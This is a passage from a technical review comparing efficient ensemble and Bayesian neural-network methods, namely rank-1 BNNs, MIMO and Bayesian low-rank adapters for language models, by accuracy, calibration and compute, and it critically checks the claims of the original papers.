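| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 81.3% | 0.692 | 0.018 | 53.8% | 2.24 | 0.117 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cauchy | 82.4% | 0.689 | 0.012 | 57.8% | 2.04 | 0.142 |

Rank-1 Bayesian networks clearly improve on BatchEnsemble, mostly by giving better-calibrated probabilities. On ImageNet, the Gaussian version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017, compared with BatchEnsemble's 0.053. On CIFAR-10, it was only 0.1 points more accurate than BatchEnsemble on the same network, but it cut ECE from 0.020 to 0.008.

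Rank-1 networks have mixed results against a deep ensemble of four full-size networks. The ensemble has slightly better accuracy and NLL on all three ordinary test sets, while the better rank-1 version has lower ECE. The Cauchy version is more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (80.5% against 77.9%), though its ECE is slightly worse. Two earlier Bayesian methods also had lower NLL on CIFAR-10, at 0.112 and 0.108, but they started from a stronger network and used 5 to 25 times as many parameters.

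The Cauchy scores also took more computation. The Cauchy version takes four draws from each of four components, or sixteen forward passes per image, whereas the deep ensemble and the Gaussian version use four passes. But the extra draws don't explain Cauchy's lead over Gaussian. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Gaussian version reached only 77.3% with sixteen passes and 77.8% with a hundred. The comparison doesn't include a deep ensemble of sixteen networks.

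The thin ensemble is a harder baseline to beat, because it has about as many parameters as a rank-1 BNN and predicts much faster. The Gaussian version performs about as well as the thin ensemble on CIFAR. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and ECE are equal, and the thin ensemble has the better NLL, 0.115 against 0.128. On CIFAR-100, the differences in accuracy, NLL and ECE are all tiny. The Cauchy version is more accurate than the thin ensemble on both benchmarks. But its ECE on corrupted CIFAR-100 images is worse, 0.142 against 0.111, so the claim that it wins on CIFAR-100 "by a significant margin across all metrics" is wrong.

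The method saves parameters but not computation. A CIFAR run made 250 passes through the training set, and every image went through all four components, so the run took as much computation as 1,000 passes with a single network, compared with 800 for training four separate networks.

Even the saving in parameters is smaller than advertised. Dusenberry and colleagues write that ten components add only 0.4% to a ResNet-50, but their ImageNet results list 25.6 million parameters for the plain network and 26.0 million for four components. That is 1.6% more, or about 0.4% per component, so ten would add about 4%. The appendix doesn't explain the difference. The advertised figure may be the cost of one component. The saving is still large, since four separate ResNet-50s have about 102 million parameters. (The paper gives 146.7 million, which matches four of the larger CIFAR networks instead.)

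### Predicting deaths in hospital

The last experiment used MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised hospital records, to predict whether patients would die. The models were recurrent networks, which read a record step by step. AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a model ranks the patients who died above those who survived, and a higher score is better.

| Model | NLL | AUC-PR | ECE |
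|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.213 | 0.390 | 0.0135 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.215 | 0.391 | 0.0162 |
| BNN with distributions on all weights | 0.221 | 0.373 | 0.0161 |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 0.209 | 0.391 | 0.0132 |
| Rank-1, Cauchy | 0.211 | 0.383 | 0.0130 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.206 | 0.396 | 0.0103 |

The deep ensemble is best on every metric, although Dusenberry and colleagues write that their model beats all the baselines. The Gaussian version barely improves on a single ordinary network, even though it averages 25 draws for each prediction. The Cauchy version's AUC-PR is even lower, and the researchers suspect that its extreme draws make deep and recurrent networks unstable to train.

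A later test with the same database also favours the deep ensemble. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) reports results for small networks trained on 44 measurements from intensive-care patients. The rank-1 BNN had an NLL of 0.317, against 0.300 for an ensemble of five. When uncertainty was used to separate newborns' records from those of the adults used in training, the rank-1 BNN scored 0.705 and the ensemble 0.738, where guessing would score 0.5. The paper's own method, which builds each weight matrix from two thin random matrices, scored 0.802, but its NLL was much worse, at 0.433. The rank-1 BNN had only about 900 more parameters than the plain network, too few for four components, so this was probably not a test of the full 2020 method.

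### The same idea in language models

Bayesian inference over a small number of parameters is now used mainly in fine-tuning large language models. The usual starting point is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained matrix $W_0$ and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 57,344 parameters instead of 12.8 million. Fine-tuning on small datasets often makes a model overconfident, and one remedy is to put a probability distribution over some of the adapter's parameters.

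BLoB, a method from 2024, puts a distribution on every entry of $A$. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, need far fewer random numbers. Their weights are

$$W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(e)\,A$$

where $e$ is a random vector with one entry per rank, so eight for a rank-8 adapter. Each entry scales one rank-1 matrix within the update. This is not the rank-1 BNN's formula, which multiplies the existing weights instead of adding to them.

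On Qwen2.5-7B, the method added 912 parameters to ordinary LoRA, while BLoB added about 1.6 million. On the small version of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, it cut ECE from 0.201 to 0.089, and accuracy fell slightly from 78.9% to 78.6%. An ensemble of three adapters only lowered ECE to 0.191. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method only cut ECE from 0.129 to 0.109, and accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 84.7%. Samplawski and colleagues found that the ensemble was often the best method overall at that size.

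*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) goes further and switches each of the eight parts on or off at random, with learned probabilities. This added 520 parameters to an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.056 and accuracy rose from 81.1% to 81.7%. Evaluation took six to eight times as long as with plain LoRA because it averaged ten draws, so this method too saves parameters but not time.

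Neither of these language-model papers cites the rank-1 paper. Samplawski and colleagues build on subspace inference, a 2019 method that infers a distribution over a few directions in a network's weight space. Dusenberry and colleagues also cited that method, so the two approaches share a source, but there is no evidence that one is based on the other.

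## Can one forward pass do the work of several networks?

BatchEnsemble and the rank-1 Bayesian network still run every image through every member. MIMO needs only one forward pass for all its members.

### Several images in, several labels out

Havasi and colleagues changed only the first and last layers. With three members, the network takes three images at once, stacked so the first layer receives nine colour channels instead of three. Three output layers, or heads, each compute their own class probabilities from the same final features.

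Each training example consists of $M$ images drawn independently from the training set. The first head has to classify the first image, the second head the second image, and so on. The loss adds up their scores, plus the usual penalty $R(\theta)$ on large weights:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(y_m\mid x_1,\dots,x_M)\Big]+R(\theta)$$

To classify a new image $x'$, one enters it $M$ times and averages the heads:

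$$p(y\mid x')=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_\theta(y_m=y\mid x',\dots,x')$$

With three inputs, MIMO adds about 0.04% to the 36.5 million parameters of Wide ResNet-28-10. The first layer has 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, so going from three input channels to nine increases its weights from 432 to 1,296, or 864 more. A CIFAR-10 head has 6,410 parameters, so two more heads add 12,820.

The independent draws are what separate the members. The second image carries no information about the first image's label, so for the first head, any feature that responds to the second image is noise. A toy example shows the effect. Let the inputs be two independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the first head try to reproduce $x_1$ with $a x_1 + b x_2$. Its expected squared error is

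$$(a-1)^2+b^2$$

which is lowest only at $a=1$, $b=0$. If the two inputs are always the same number, the error becomes $(a+b-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $a+b=1$, and nothing pushes the two paths apart.

Giving a network several output heads but only one input image has the same weakness. Every feature is useful to every head, so the heads make nearly identical predictions. Havasi and colleagues tested this with three heads on CIFAR-10 and got 95.9% accuracy and an NLL of 0.161, no better than an ordinary network.

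### Do separate subnetworks form?

Havasi and colleagues call the path from one input to its matching output a subnetwork. To test whether these paths are separate, they held one image fixed, varied the others, and measured how much each of the network's 8,190 internal signals changed. Almost every signal varied with only one of the inputs.

They also trained a small network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell along the straight line between one subnetwork's weights and another's. The subnetworks were therefore in distinct low-loss regions, as separately trained networks are. When the network had several heads but took only one image as input, all the heads were in the same region. This test could vary only the first and last layers, because the subnetworks share the rest.

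On Wide ResNet-28-10, MIMO's subnetworks disagreed with one another about as often as separately trained networks, and more often than BatchEnsemble's members. *MixMo* (Ramé, Sun and Cord, 2021) also found MIMO about as diverse as separate networks on CIFAR-100. It divided the number of errors on which two predictors differ by the number they share, and the ratio was about 0.77 for MIMO and 0.76 for separate networks. So MIMO's diversity looks real, while the 2026 image tests did not find such diversity in BatchEnsemble.

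### How many subnetworks fit?

Subnetworks that share nothing have to split the network between them. Sun, Ramé and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures* that this uses weights inefficiently. A subnetwork with $1/M$ of the channels has only $1/M^2$ of the weights. Three equal subnetworks in a Wide ResNet-28-10 would have about 4 million weights each, or 12 million in total. The other 24 million weights would connect channels in different subnetworks and would have to be close to zero.

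Havasi and colleagues found that each subnetwork got slowly worse as they added more, while the subnetworks' averaged predictions were best with two to four. Accuracy peaked with fewer subnetworks than likelihood did. Stronger penalties on the weights, which leave less usable capacity, hurt MIMO more than an ordinary network, especially when it had many subnetworks.

Later papers often repeat that it is hard to fit more than two subnetworks with MIMO. The claim goes back to Ramé and colleagues, who trained MIMO on CIFAR-100 with the same Wide ResNet-28-10. When they went from two subnetworks to three, the accuracy of individual subnetworks fell from 79.8% to 77.7%, and the ensemble's accuracy generally fell too. This limit is somewhat stricter than the original paper's, which used three subnetworks on this benchmark.

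The gain depends on the size of the network as well as the number of subnetworks. Ramé and colleagues also tested a close relative of MIMO, which adds the two encoded images in random proportions, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. In a ResNet-18 of normal width, with four times the usual training, it reached 62.9% accuracy, against 62.6% for the plain network. At three times the width, it reached 68.4%, against 65.8%.

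ResNet-50 is too small for two independent subnetworks on ImageNet, so Havasi and colleagues relaxed the independence. They made the second image a copy of the first with probability $\rho$ and drew it independently otherwise. In the toy example, suppose the first head takes a share $b$ of its answer from the other input, so that $a=1-b$. The expected error is then $2(1-\rho)b^2$, which at $\rho=0.6$ is 40% of the error with independent inputs for the same $b$. This lets the subnetworks share some features, but as $\rho$ approaches 1 they become copies of each other. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 74% to 77% depending on $\rho$, and was highest at $\rho=0.6$. A bad choice of $\rho$ leaves MIMO below the ordinary network's 76.1%.

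Sun and colleagues tried to make the subnetworks share features without copying the images. They started from MixMo, Ramé and colleagues' improved version of MIMO, which pastes a patch of one image's early features into the other's instead of adding the two. In a narrow Wide ResNet-28-2, the two heads' use of the final features overlapped by only 5%. They then let each head read only the region that came from its own image, and started both input encoders from the same values. The overlap rose to 99%, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 74.8% to 79.0%. But each subnetwork alone also scored 79.0%, so the improvement came from making the two subnetworks effectively one. A version that gradually withdrew the separation by region during training kept the subnetworks partly distinct. Each scored 76.7% alone, and their averaged predictions scored 79.0%, so in a network that small, keeping the members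 different did not improve accuracy over full sharing. In the wider ResNet-28-5, the gradual version did slightly better than full sharing, 82.4% against 82.1%.

### What "for free" leaves out

Havasi and colleagues say the benefits of multiple predictions come "for free". They compared MIMO with TreeNet, an older design whose members share the early layers but each have their own final block and output layer. MIMO used three subnetworks on CIFAR and two on ImageNet, and TreeNet had the same number of members in each case.

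| Benchmark | Predictor | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MIMO | 96.4% | 0.123 | 0.010 | 0.639 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | TreeNet | 95.9% | 0.158 | 0.018 | 0.961 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | MIMO | 82.0% | 0.690 | 0.022 | 0.639 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | TreeNet | 80.8% | 0.777 | 0.047 | 0.961 ms |
| ImageNet | MIMO | 77.5% | 0.887 | 0.037 | 0.635 ms |
| ImageNet | TreeNet | 78.1% | 0.852 | 0.017 | 0.848 ms |

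The description is fair for prediction. On CIFAR, MIMO takes only 1% longer than one ordinary network and gets most of the improvement that an ensemble of four separate networks gives. On CIFAR-100, it raises accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 for the full ensemble, and reduces ECE by nearly as much as the ensemble does.

Training MIMO, however, takes about as much computation as training an ensemble, as Havasi and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix. They repeated every image within a batch, four times on CIFAR and twice on ImageNet, so that each copy was grouped with different images. This technique, which they call batch repetition, makes the updates less noisy. They also trained for more epochs (passes through the training set). On CIFAR, 250 epochs with four copies come to 1,000 passes per image, compared with 200 for one network and 800 for four. On ImageNet, MIMO needs 300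 passes per image, compared with 90 for one network and 360 for four.

Ramé and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of this extra computation has better uses. Their ordinary network reached 81.6% on CIFAR-100, well above the 79.8% in the original comparison. MIMO scored 82.4% with twice the training and 83.1% with four times. Two separate networks scored about the same (83.2%) with only twice the training, but they need two passes to predict. A single network trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image onto another and mixes their labels to match, reached 84.1% with no extra training. CutMix can also be combined with an ensemble. The close relative of MIMO that mixes images in random proportions reached 85.5% with CutMix and four times the training. But for anyone who wants a better network without more computation per prediction, CutMix is probably the first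 thing to try.

On ImageNet, TreeNet is more accurate than MIMO and has less than half its ECE, but it takes about a third longer to predict. It also beats the full ensemble of four on all three measures, although it trained for 150 epochs and the ensemble's networks for 90 each.

The thin ensemble is the tougher baseline for MIMO on CIFAR, and it takes only 29% longer per image. Across accuracy, NLL and ECE on the ordinary and corrupted versions of both benchmarks, the thin ensemble does better in eight of twelve comparisons, MIMO does better in three, and they tie in one. Most of the margins on ordinary images are small, but on corrupted CIFAR-10 the thin ensemble's ECE is 0.089 and MIMO's is 0.112. The thin ensemble also takes about a fifth as much compute to train as MIMO. A half-width network needs about a quarter of the arithmetic of a full one, so training four of them for the usual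 200 epochs takes about as much compute as training one full network.

MIMO's calibration on ImageNet is weak as well. On ImageNet-C it raises accuracy from 40.5% to 43.3%, but its ECE is almost the same as the single network's, at 0.106 against 0.105. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes, accuracy rises from 64.4% to 65.7% while ECE worsens from 0.074 to 0.084. The small gain in ECE on the ordinary test set is doubtful, because the single network's ECE is 0.039 in the main comparison, slightly worse than MIMO's 0.037, but 0.032 in the appendix. Havasi and colleagues write that MIMO consistently outperforms other methods across these shifts, which is true of accuracy and likelihood but not of calibration.

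### MIMO in other hands

The best later results come from a task that involves predicting a number for every pixel. *Probabilistic MIMO U-Net*, by Baumann, Roßberg and Schmitt, adapts the U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to a compact representation and expands it again. Each subnetwork has its own first and last blocks, and all share the core. The subnetworks learned at different speeds, so the researchers gave more weight to whichever had the higher recent loss. On NYU Depth v2, a dataset for estimating distances in indoor photographs, this cut the average error from 0.026 to 0.020 and ECE from 0.029 to 0.008.

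An ensemble of five U-Nets was still far more accurate there, with an average error of 0.012, but its ECE was 0.030 and it took 14 milliseconds instead of 4. On a second dataset, where the network estimates vegetation from satellite radar, two subnetworks had nearly the same average error as the ensemble (0.121 against 0.120) and a much lower ECE (0.030 against 0.175). Four subnetworks did worse than two on error and likelihood.

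Baumann and colleagues also found that input repetition, which helps when capacity is limited, reduces the diversity MIMO is meant to provide. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.7 on the indoor photographs reduced the error from 0.020 to 0.014. But the subnetworks' predictions moved closer together, which leads to underestimates of epistemic uncertainty, and ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.047.

In *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library for uncertainty methods, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) tested MIMO on a wider range of tasks. For ImageNet, they used ViT-B/16, a transformer they first trained on a larger set of photographs, and their deep ensemble had three members. For the driving task, they used a U-Net with four subnetworks and $\rho=0.5$ to label every pixel of synthetic street scenes from the MUAD dataset. The overlap score for this task measures how well predicted regions match the true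 ones. Scores for unfamiliar content are on the same scale as in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | One network | MIMO | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 80.67% | 80.59% | 82.19% |
| ImageNet, NLL | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, very different images | 0.908 | 0.891 | 0.921 |
| Driving, overlap | 71.55% | 70.95% | 74.93% |
| Driving, ECE | 0.0051 | 0.0044 | 0.0158 |
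| Driving, unfamiliar objects | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.840 |

MIMO performs about as well as a single network here and clearly beats the ensemble only on ECE for street scenes. It did worse on smaller problems. When Lafage and colleagues put five subnetworks into a perceptron with 50 hidden units to predict Boston house prices, NLL was 0.052, compared with −0.134 for a single network. In time-series classification with four subnetworks, MIMO was less accurate than one network on at least seven of eight datasets, and on one of them, Inline Skate, accuracy fell from 40.4% to 26.2%. Given the capacity argument, we would expect MIMO to do poorly with four or five subnetworks in a modest network, so these results are better evidence of how it performs without careful sizing than of how well it can perform.

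*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the name MIMO, but for a method that works differently. It cites MixMo for the two-subnetwork limit and avoids that limit by giving each member its own rank-1 factors. Its layers are BatchEnsemble layers, including the random sign initialization, so the "single forward pass" again processes one larger batch.

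The task is to learn how to act from a fixed record of past actions. A network estimates the future reward of each possible action, and its estimates tend to be too high for actions that aren't in the record. Nguyen and colleagues use the lowest of the ensemble members' estimates. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so it falls further below the mean when the members disagree more.

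On 15 datasets of simulated robot movement, the method averaged 83.6 points, compared with 74.4 for PBRL, an earlier method with separate networks. On one dataset, it took 17.8 seconds per training epoch, while PBRL took 103. Nguyen and colleagues also changed the losses and updated the policy less often, and they report no run with separate networks under the same losses, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the rank-1 layers. The number of members also needed careful tuning. On one walking task, the method scored 112.8 with ten members, 23 with fifteen and 0.4 with twenty.
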